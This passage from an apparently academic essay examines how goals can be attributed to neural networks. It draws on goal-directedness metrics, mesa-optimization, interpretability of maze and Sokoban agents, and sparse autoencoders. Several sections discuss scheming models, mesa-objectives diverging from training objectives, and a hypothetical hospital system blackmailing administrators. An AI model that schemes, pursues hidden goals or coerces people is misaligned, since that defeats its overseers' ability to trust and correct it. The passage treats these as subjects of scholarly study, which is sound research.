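for each possible answer c, at several frequencies ω. When c is the right answer, every cosine is 1. A wrong answer can come close at one frequency but not at all of them. If one step around the circle is 1/113 of a turn, the answer 38 scores 0.998, almost as much as 37. If one step is 40/113 of a turn, it scores −0.61.

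Early in training, the network memorized its training examples and got most new sums wrong. It then gradually built the circular computation, but leftovers from memorization interfered, so it kept giving wrong answers to new sums even though part of it could work out the right ones. Its accuracy on new sums rose sharply once training had removed the leftovers. Millière and Rathkopf count the errors made during this interference as performance failures in a network that already had the competence.

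A skeptic can reply that the weights at that stage determined a single function, wrong answers included, and that the network computed it perfectly. The skeptic can also say that the researchers called one component the algorithm and the other interference because they already knew how to add. But they also had a reason that doesn't depend on the right answers. The circular component handled all 12,769 pairs of numbers by one procedure, whereas the memorizing component stored answers to particular pairs. No separate procedure seems to have produced the wrong answers to new sums. If the researchers had found a component that detected large numbers and output 5, quus would have been the better description.

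The algorithm helped the researchers locate the errors, but it did not determine what counted as an error. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) recounts how other researchers soon found a second algorithm for the same task, called Pizza, where the original was called Clock. Both are algorithms for modular addition because of the answers they give. The task is also unusually easy to check, since anyone can run all 12,769 sums, and there is no larger sum on which a quus-like function could differ.

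### Measuring aim apart from ability

An agent can miss a goal because it lacks the ability to reach it or because it is not trying to. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a measure that allows for agents of every level of competence. They imagine a model agent that pursues a goal more or less reliably, choose the level of reliability that best predicts the real agent, and compare its predictions with random guessing:

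MEG = average of [log p(action) − log(1/number of actions)]

Here p is the probability that the model agent gives to the action the real agent takes. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, where "maximum entropy" means that the model agent is as random as possible at each level of performance. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best model agent also does so 80 percent of the time, so the average of log p is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

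A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because that is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Even so, we can't tell from a score of 0.19 whether the mouse has a poor sense of smell or only a mild interest in cheese.

If nobody knows the goal, the measure uses whichever goal in a chosen set scores highest. It therefore tends to count behavior as success at a different goal rather than failure at the expected one. For the agent that follows green on small grids and runs to the corner on large ones, SWITCH will score higher than GREEN if the set includes SWITCH. MacDermott and colleagues can exclude the trivial goal of taking whatever actions the agent takes by measuring only goals about outcomes, but this doesn't exclude SWITCH, which is also about outcomes.

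Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure ability separately. Their formula is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates heights when that is its only task, then simulate how tall its towers would be if it used this ability fully. Suppose towers average 15 cm when built at random, 16 when built by the model, 17 in the simulation and 17.5 when built perfectly. Then GD is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. The model's towers are 1.5 cm shorter than perfect ones, with 0.5 cm due to lack of ability and 1 cm due to ability the model didn't use.

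Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in early 2025, and most did not use their abilities fully. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then didn't. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap between what it could do and what it did.

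A low GD counts against the explanation that a model tried its best and failed, but it doesn't show what the model was doing instead. Everitt and colleagues point out that they measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish quickly. A model whose goal was to build a reasonably tall tower quickly might have taken exactly the right number of measurements. The method also assumes that a model tries harder on the small tasks used to measure its abilities than on the larger one.

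A third approach is to look for a false belief behind the failure. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked a language model to move to a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15. They trained a probe to decode a map of the agent, the goal and the walls from the model's activations. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the model often had the intended goal but a poor map. Some of this agreement must be chance, since there are only four moves, and the model's moves as a whole fit the real grid better than the decoded one. When a grid contained a key that opened nothing, however, 75 percent of the wrong moves went toward the key. The researchers suspect that the model associated keys with progress in games, which is closer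 to a competing goal than to a poor map.

### When an output counts as an error

Self-correction is good evidence of a mistake. If the engineer lets the run continue after her agent reaches the corner, the agent may turn around and go to the green square. If its goal were SWITCH, it would have no reason to turn around. But a lack of self-correction tells us little, because an agent can make mistakes without ever correcting them, as Smith does when she forgets to carry. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) even found that language models made more errors on long tasks when they could see their own earlier errors, though thinking before answering reduced the effect.

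A better test is to give the system more of whatever it may lack, such as time, memory or a clearer input, without changing its weights. If the agent's runs to the corner are failed attempts at GREEN, this help should make them rarer, but if its goal is SWITCH, the help should, if anything, make them more reliable. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental language model that can repeat its internal computation before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. With few repetitions it preferred "jars", and with more it preferred "glow sticks". The weights were the same throughout, so it is reasonable to call "jars" an error.

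*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) doubts that the distinction between competence and performance applies to current models, because there is no reason to think more time or memory would change how they handle deeply nested sentences. But extra computation did help with the glow sticks, so the objection is weak in that case. Kripke's complaint that nobody knows what a person would do with a vastly larger brain is also weak here, because the engineer allows only a few more steps.

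The remaining test is to look for a localized malfunction. Fodor's asymmetric dependence already supplied a version of this test, in which the engineer repairs a misfiring component and sees whether the agent then follows green. The component has to be part of the computation that produces the output, and a model's written reasoning may not be. In the recursive addition test, Qwen3-32B removed the last digits correctly in over 99.9 percent of steps but got the carry right only 49.4 percent of the time, which looks like a fault in carrying. But only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its written steps, so correcting the written carries might not have changed its answers.

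With some agents, these tests may give the engineer no reason to call the run to the corner either a mistake or a success. Her network might do the same fixed amount of computation on every grid, already receive a perfectly clear input, and never turn back from the corner. It might also use the same weights to follow green on small grids and to run to the corner on large ones, so that she can't change one behavior without spoiling the other.

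## Explicit objectives and distributed heuristics inside networks

An engineer might be able to read a network's goal directly if the network stored it in one place. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) describes a kind of network in which this might be possible. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A chess program that tries out sequences of moves and scores the resulting positions is an optimizer in this sense.

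Whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it works inside, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective used to train a network the base objective. If the trained network runs a search of its own, the objective it uses in that search is its mesa-objective. They also define a behavioral objective, which is whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's behavior. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, but it has no mesa-objective because it doesn't search.

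This seems to help with pairs like GREEN and CORNER. If the grid network is an optimizer, its search may use only one of these objectives even before anyone moves the green square. But Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they only assume search is sufficient to produce coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether it is necessary or sufficient.

A network can also do well in training without searching. It might have learned many heuristics, or rules of thumb, that each apply in a certain context. For example, the grid agent might turn toward green when green is close and otherwise go up or right. Hubinger and colleagues thought this was more likely for many networks of the time, because developers used far more computation to train them than to run them.

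### Whether training would produce a goal slot

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain when a network would learn to search. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. Suppose training can apply P bits in all, and the environment has N kinds of situation that each need a separate policy. The network can apply x bits of search to whatever situation it is in, but training has to spend f(x) bits to give it that ability and must divide the rest among the N situations. The total for each situation is

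(P − f(x))/N + x.

Let P be 1,000 and, for illustration, let f(x) be x². With 4 kinds of situation, the best choice is 2 bits of search, which raises the total from 250 bits to 251. With 60 kinds, the best choice is 30 bits, which raises the total from 16.7 bits to 31.7. Search therefore helps much more when situations are more varied.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope doubt that training will produce a goal that is separate from the rest of the network. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming they criticize, had noted that some people talk as if a network had a "goal slot". If it did, someone could put a new goal in the slot and the rest of the network would pursue it just as well. Belrose and Pope think such a slot would be inefficient. They quote Beren Millidge's argument that a network able to pursue any goal must keep information that is useless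 for its present one, and can't tailor its methods to its actual task. They add that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained parts.

The point about assembly is weak evidence, because a network that engineers train as a whole might still develop some separation. Millidge's point is stronger, but it depends on the training task. The grid network had only one goal to reach, so it had no use for flexibility. A language model has to pursue whatever goal its user types, which requires much of the flexibility that Millidge thinks is resource-intensive.

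### Goal reductionism and the hospital

Belrose and Pope use "goal realism" for the view that an agent's goal is more fundamental than its behavior and explains it. They favor goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is a way of sorting patterns of behavior. On this view, the network learns a collection of heuristics, which people can describe as a goal if they find that convenient. They count Dennett, Paul and Patricia Churchland, and Alex Rosenberg as allies. But they acknowledge that Rosenberg and the Churchlands deny that any mental state is about anything, which is a much more radical view. If that view is right, the grid agent does not have the goal GREEN, but people do not have desires for particular things either.

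They also hold that an agent's goal can't change unless its behavior would change in some possible situation, since a difference in goals alone would have no practical consequences. So SWITCH and "GREEN with mistakes on large grids" are the same goal if they call for the same moves everywhere. Someone who only wants to predict the agent can accept this, but it is harder for someone who needs to know what the agent wants, like Armstrong and Mindermann's helper.

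They argue that even a network with an explicit objective need not have that objective as its goal. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for N plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's odds of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest odds. The system fits the definition of an optimizer because it searches and represents an objective, but what it does also depends on which plans the language model tends to write.

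Suppose that one plan in 10,000 tells the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, and that the classifier gives this plan the best possible score. If N is 10, such a plan will turn up for about one operation in 1,000. If N is 100,000, it will almost always turn up, and the system will choose it. The objective is the same in both cases, but with the larger N the hospital will almost never perform surgery. Belrose and Pope also argue that a larger N would not lead the system to scheme, for example by blackmailing administrators into canceling every operation. The classifier learned from records of ordinary medical plans, so nothing in its training would make blackmail score best.

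They are right that the engineer can't predict a system's behavior from its objective alone, but they may not have described the objective correctly. Perhaps the classifier estimates the odds of a lawsuit, and its estimate for endless cleaning is badly wrong, since untreated patients would presumably sue. Or perhaps it measures how much a plan resembles past plans that led to no lawsuit, in which case its score for endless cleaning is correct and the hospital with the larger N is pursuing its objective very well. Choosing between these descriptions is Fodor's disjunction problem again, so the example is as much about the content of an explicit objective as about its influence.

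Belrose and Pope report that Carlsmith, in comments on a draft, put more weight on a looser argument: there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so the possibility deserves to be taken seriously. This argument does not mention a slot for a goal, but Belrose and Pope reply that it still treats an undefined set of "ways" as if they were equally likely. One commenter on the published essay offered a version based on simplicity. "The goal is" takes fewer words than "The goal is helpfulness", so a simple network might leave its goal to be whatever random data happened to follow. That could happen only if training had first built a slot for the goal.

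Other commenters objected that people seem to have internal goals, and that some change to a person's brain could make her steadily pursue different ones. Anyone making a general argument against inner goals would have to explain why it doesn't apply to people. This is a good objection, although Rosenberg would deny that people are any different. Another commenter disputed the claim that talk of a network's hidden goals is unfalsifiable, since that would be true only if nobody could ever look inside and check.

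### A network that goes for the cheese or the corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside a 3.5-million-weight maze network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it, sometimes goes to the top right, and in some mazes reaches neither.

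The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split at some square. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4 percent of the time, while a formula that used three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time. One of these, the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, helped predict the agent's choice even when the researchers controlled for the number of steps. They concluded that seeing nearby cheese triggers the agent to pursue it.

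A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 that mark where the cheese is. They then ran the network on one maze while replacing the activations in those 11 channels with ones recorded in another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the split in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, compared with 11 percent when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze. Putting real cheese there worked better, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

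Mini and colleagues call these channels representations of a goal, but they might just represent where the cheese is. If a woman wants cheese and someone convinces her that it is in the cellar, she will go there, but what she wants hasn't changed. The altered network fits this description well. It sometimes doesn't respond to the false signal, just as the original network sometimes doesn't respond to real cheese.

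The researchers also tried to reduce the agent's interest in cheese. They recorded how the activations changed when cheese was present, then subtracted that difference while the network ran. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese. They found that the subtraction often has the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so although this looks more like a change of desire, it could also be a change of belief. An engineer with complete access to the activations therefore still faces Davidson's problem of separating belief from desire.

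A similar edit made the agent more likely to go to the top-right corner, and the researchers could combine the two edits without either interfering with the other. This is some evidence of partly separate mechanisms for the cheese and the corner. But adding the cheese difference a second time did not make the agent more likely to go to the cheese, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it less likely to go to the corner. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several context-dependent goals, with "redundant, distributed, and retargetable" representations.

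### Plans in Sokoban networks

A network that plans should be closer to the explicit case. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays on 8 by 8 boards with four boxes and has no built-in model of the game. They asked whether it had nevertheless learned to form plans, evaluate them by their predicted consequences, and act on them.

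The researchers trained probes on the network's activations to predict whether the agent would later step onto each square, whether it would later push a box off it, and the direction in each case. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Across the whole board, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent seemed to abandon some that turned out to be blocked. The routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

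Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long path. The agent normally chose the short path. They altered its activations to mark the short path as one it would never use and to direct it along the long path. As a control, they made changes of similar size using random probes. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent solved the level by the long path.

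| Path changed | Probes | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | trained | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's | random | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's | trained | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's | random | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

A plan is different from a goal, but these results are also evidence about the agent's goal. The researchers counted an attempt to change the agent's route as a success only if the agent still got every box onto a target. In successful attempts, the agent therefore reached the same outcome by a different route, as one would expect if it were aiming at that outcome.

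In a similar network, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found plans that predict the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the agent paces in cycles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. An interpreter who saw only the moves might easily think the pacing was aimless.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how this second network plans. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 store routes. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the network's success rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Some of the network's weights extend a route square by square. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes for a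 box compete, the stronger suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found a real mesa-optimizer. They think the activations along a route resemble an estimate of its value, with targets adding to it and obstacles subtracting from it. But the activations do not reflect the route's length, which affected the training reward. Each step reduced that reward by 0.1, so shorter solutions received more. The agent favors short routes only because routes grow a few squares at a time, and a short one usually connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

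It is unclear whether this agent's goal includes finding short solutions. Perhaps its goal is just to get the boxes onto the targets, and its search happens to find short routes first. Or perhaps its goal is to do so in few moves, and the researchers fooled its crude method of comparing route lengths. The first description fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition better, because under that definition the objective is only what the search scores. But the route that connects first gains strength and suppresses its rival, so this competition is arguably part of the scoring. Researchers understand the mechanism unusually well here, and the remaining disagreement is about where the search ends and the objective begins.

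It is less doubtful that the agent's goal involves boxes and targets. When the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, a network trained on 10 by 10 boards solved a 40 by 40 level. Extending routes further made the agent better at getting boxes onto targets, as we would expect if that is at least part of what the agent is trying to do.

### Language models

Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that large language models have robust internal representations. One of their examples is the Othello network that Chalmers discusses, which learned from lists of moves. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. When researchers left all the games that began with one of these moves out of the training data, the network played those games as well as the others. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models also have the stable dispositions to act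 that beliefs and desires require.

The best evidence that they do comes from coding agents, which divide a task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the user supplies the agent's goal and that each session starts afresh. An agent's behavior also reflects its original training on text, its later training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's prompt, with no clear order of priority among them. Its apparent goals may be a "patchwork" of competing dispositions. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat, because a slight change in the wording of a prompt can produce very different behavior.

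They suggest two possible replies. The first is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another wrote yesterday. The second is that the model pursues a single stable goal in every conversation, such as pleasing the user, and does not always say what it believes. These replies attribute different goals to the same model on the same evidence. The second is worth testing if it makes definite predictions, for example that the model will deliberately lose at chess to a user who would love to win. If "pleasing the user" is interpreted broadly enough to cover whatever the model does, it is no more informative than the bottle cap's objective.

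Goldstein and Levinstein expect access to a model's internals to be less useful to interpretationists than to people who think beliefs and desires are inner states with particular causal roles. They also mention, but don't pursue, the possibility that language models differ so much from existing minds that there is no determinate fact about how our concepts apply to them.

### A searching network and a patchwork network

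Suppose the engineer finds an explicit search in her grid network. One component predicts where each possible route would end and labels that cell. A second component scores a route 1 if its last cell is labeled A, and 0 otherwise. The agent takes the shortest route that scores 1. The first component labels the green square A on grids up to 10 by 10, but labels the corner A on larger grids.

The engineer can read that this network's objective is to reach a cell labeled A, but she still has to find out what A means. If it means "green square", the goal is GREEN and the first component makes false predictions on large grids. If it means "the cell that SWITCH rewards", the predictions are all true and the goal is SWITCH. Finding the explicit objective has helped her, because she now knows which label to investigate. If the network also uses A to predict, say, what color the agent will see when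 it arrives, that prediction will be wrong on a large grid, and she will have a good reason to call A a mistaken belief about green. She has no such reason if the network uses A only to choose routes.

Now suppose that she finds no search, only two rules. If the green square is within 5 moves, the agent goes toward it. Otherwise, the agent goes toward the top-right corner, alternating between right and up where possible. Suppose the green square is at (9, 4). An agent that starts at (1, 1) heads for the corner, comes within 5 moves of the green square at (4, 4), and turns toward it. An agent that starts at (1, 10) moves along the top row, never comes within 5 moves of the green square, and stops in the corner.

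We could say that this agent wants the green square when it is near and the corner when it is not, or that it always wants the green square but can't see very far and expects green to be in the corner. The engineer can test the second description by checking whether information about a distant green square's position reaches any part of the network that affects the agent's moves. It does, because the network uses the distance to choose a rule, so limited sight is a bad explanation. The agent could still be described as having one conditional goal, two goals that take turns, or two habits and no goal. The engineer already knows both rules and exactly when each applies, and it is hard to see what further fact about the network could decide between these descriptions. Even so, she can predict where the agent will end up from any starting cell on any grid.

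## Different feature dictionaries and algorithms for the same network

In the grid examples, the engineer found neat components, such as one that marks a cell and one that scores a route. In a real network she finds only a large number of activations, and she has to divide them into parts before she can ask what any part does. Researchers who divide the same network by the same method often get different parts, and very different algorithms can pass the same tests of whether the network runs them. An engineer who reads a goal off a network therefore relies on one of many possible divisions.

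### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers look for features because many neurons, which would be the simplest parts to study, respond to several unrelated things. The state of a layer with 768 neurons is a list of 768 numbers, one activation per neuron. A feature is a fixed pattern of such numbers that can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. A sparse dictionary is a set of features such that each state is the sum of a few of them.

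A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary from examples of states, without labels. Its encoder turns a state x into a list f of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder adds up the features in those strengths to give a reconstruction x̂. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the quantity that training minimizes, apart from an optional extra term, as

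‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. S(f) is a penalty that grows with the number or strength of the active features, and the researcher chooses λ to set how much the penalty counts.

Suppose a network sees one colored shape at a time, either red or blue and either a circle or a square. Its state is four numbers giving the amounts of red, blue, circle and square, so a red square is (1, 0, 0, 1). One dictionary has separate features for red, blue, circle and square, and uses two of them for each input. Another has combined features for red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square, and uses one per input. Both dictionaries have four features and reconstruct every state perfectly. If S counts the active features and λ is 0.1, the penalty λS for each input is 0.2 with the separate features and 0.1 with the combined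 ones. Training therefore favors the combined features, although the network stores color and shape separately.

Different inputs can reverse this. A pale red square might have the state (0.5, 0, 0, 1). The combined feature for a red square always contains red and square in equal amounts, so its closest approximation is (0.75, 0, 0, 0.75).

| Input | Cost with separate features | Cost with combined features |
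|---|---|---|
| Red square | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Pale red square | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.125 + 0.1 = 0.225 |

If enough of the inputs are pale, training will favor the separate features. So the dictionary a researcher gets depends on her inputs and penalty as well as on the network.

### Different sizes and different starting weights

Leask and colleagues use a similar example, with three colors and three shapes, to explain why larger dictionaries might combine features that smaller ones keep apart. They asked whether sparse autoencoders find "canonical units," meaning features that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

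Researchers tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by adding features to it from a larger one. Some of the added features made the reconstruction worse because they repeated what the smaller dictionary already contained, but others improved it. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

To test whether features could be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of a 49,152-feature dictionary, treating each feature as if it were a state of the network. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. It split a feature for the Android operating system into features for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. These parts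 accounted for only 55 percent of the variation among the original features. But given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini, another language model, picked the correct original feature from five options 73 percent of the time. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, and say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

Even with the size fixed, an autoencoder's random starting weights can greatly affect which features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in those weights. They matched up the features of each pair and counted a feature as shared if it and its match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction) in both the encoder and the decoder. The two autoencoders shared only 30 percent of their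 features for the language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features in each dictionary, and 42 percent for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 32,000.

As more dictionaries were trained, the share of features unique to one dictionary fell only slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features were interpretable, so they weren't simply noise. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than as a list of the features the network really uses.

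Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that this is too pessimistic, because researchers can make dictionaries much more consistent. They measure consistency by the average similarity of matched features, and reached 0.80 on Pythia 160M with TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each state and set the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose's percentages instead count close matches, so the results can't be compared directly. Song and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries and chose each method's settings to maximize consistency. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK dictionaries depended more on the starting weights than dictionaries trained with a penalty on feature strength, whereas Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent methods.

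Song and colleagues are right that low agreement in one experiment doesn't show that agreement is impossible. But even if different runs agreed closely, the features they found might not be the network's own. In the colored shapes example, every run might learn the combined features because they have a lower penalty, and the runs would then all agree on the wrong features.

### When a dictionary is unique

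Song and colleagues rely on a theorem that gives conditions under which only one dictionary fits, apart from the order and scale of its features. The data must be varied enough, and the dictionary must reconstruct them exactly, using at most a fixed number k of features for each state. The dictionary must also meet the spark condition, which requires that two different combinations of up to k features never add up to the same state.

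The combined features meet the spark condition when k is 1 but not when k is 2, since a red circle plus a blue square is the same state as a red square plus a blue circle. The separate features meet it when k is 2, but when k is 1 they can't reconstruct a colored shape. So even where the theorem applies, it gives one dictionary for each k, and the researcher has to choose k.

The requirement on the data matters too. Take any pattern of four numbers, add it to both shape features and subtract it from both color features. Every input has exactly one color and one shape, so the pattern cancels and the new dictionary fits the four colored shapes just as well. To rule out such changes, the researcher needs inputs that mix the features in other ways. The theorem guarantees that a suitable set of

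k × C(d, k)²

examples is enough, where d is the number of features and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For four features used two at a time, that is 2 × 6², or 72. For the 16,384 features in Song and colleagues' dictionaries, it would be about 36 quadrillion even if each state used only two, and they trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

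Real networks also fail to meet the requirement of exact reconstruction. Leask and colleagues' largest GPT-2 dictionary still had some error, though less than half that of their smallest. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether autoencoders learn dictionaries with a unique solution, and argues that the usual encoder is too simple to find the solutions for which a useful theory exists. The classic results also assume that the network's states are sums of a few features. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) makes this assumption explicit when it derives one of these results. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) drops the assumption and examines what the best dictionary looks like for other kinds of data, which seems safer because nobody knows how a network's states arise.

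Song and colleagues tested what happens when the conditions fail, using synthetic data with a known set of true features. When a dictionary had room for 160 features and the data contained only 80, it matched the true features well (0.95), but two runs agreed less with each other (0.77) because each could pick different near-copies of the same feature. When the dictionary had room for 80 features and the data contained 800, the match with the true features fell to 0.75 and the agreement between runs fell to 0.60. In Pythia, the most frequently active matched features had an average similarity of 0.96, and the least frequently active had 0.51.

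A later result makes some of this disagreement look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the states and predict the network's output. The features that change from run to run have little effect individually, but often belong to groups that together cover the same small region of the space of states. Similarly, if one surveyor maps a field using north and east as axes and another uses the directions of the fences, either map can be converted into the other even though none of the axes match.

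### Many circuits in one small network

Researchers also want to know what steps a network carries out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests pick out a single answer. They used networks small enough to check almost exhaustively, trained on tasks such as XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and gives 0 otherwise. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. For inputs A and B, two of them are:

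- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

To find out which steps a network uses, researchers can look for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives all the right answers when the rest is removed, and then work out which logical step each of its neurons performs. In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 such circuits. The circuits had 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

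A single neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if we count any activation above 0.5 as "yes", and "A and B" if we count only activations above 1.5. The interpretation of later neurons has to fit the cutoff we choose, which rules out some choices but evidently leaves a great many.

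The other way is to start with an algorithm and search for neurons that match its steps. Researchers test a proposed match with an interchange intervention, in which they copy activations from one run of the network into another. For example, suppose we propose that certain neurons hold the value of "A and B" in the first XOR algorithm. When both inputs are 1, that value is 1 and the output is 0. If we replace those neurons' activations with the ones from a run in which both inputs were 0, the value should become 0 and the output should change to 1. The match is perfect if the network's output agrees with the algorithm's for every pair of runs. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms on the same network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

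As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

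These totals exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit is a part of the network that could do the computation by itself, and a network can contain several such parts. The neuron with activations 0, 1 and 2 adds its inputs, and it has rival interpretations only because we insisted on describing its activation as yes or no. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that interpretations can differ because they describe a circuit at different levels of detail, and that every circuit has at least one interpretation, namely itself. But whether this network first computes "or" or first computes "A and not B" is a definite question, and both answers can pass the usual tests.

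Méloux and colleagues suggest this may not matter to people who only want to predict and control a network. They accept that their networks are tiny compared with language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to go away in larger networks should explain why.

### Rocks and random networks

To match an algorithm with a network, a researcher needs a mapping from activations to the algorithm's steps. The simplest mappings assign a group of neurons to each step, but these often fail because networks tend to spread information over many neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the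 results. No groups of neurons matched these steps, but researchers found a match after rotating the space of activations, which means measuring the activations along new axes.

Allowing rotations raises the question of why more complicated mappings should not be allowed too. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under a few conditions they consider reasonable. The main conditions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some state that would produce it. The mapping can then perform the computation itself by identifying the input from the network's state, calculating what the algorithm would do at that step, and choosing a new state that gives the output the algorithm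 calls for.

Sutter and colleagues also trained complicated mappings on real networks. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. Their mappings perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to untrained language models with random weights. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a mapping will work on new inputs, but they tested the mappings on examples held back from training.

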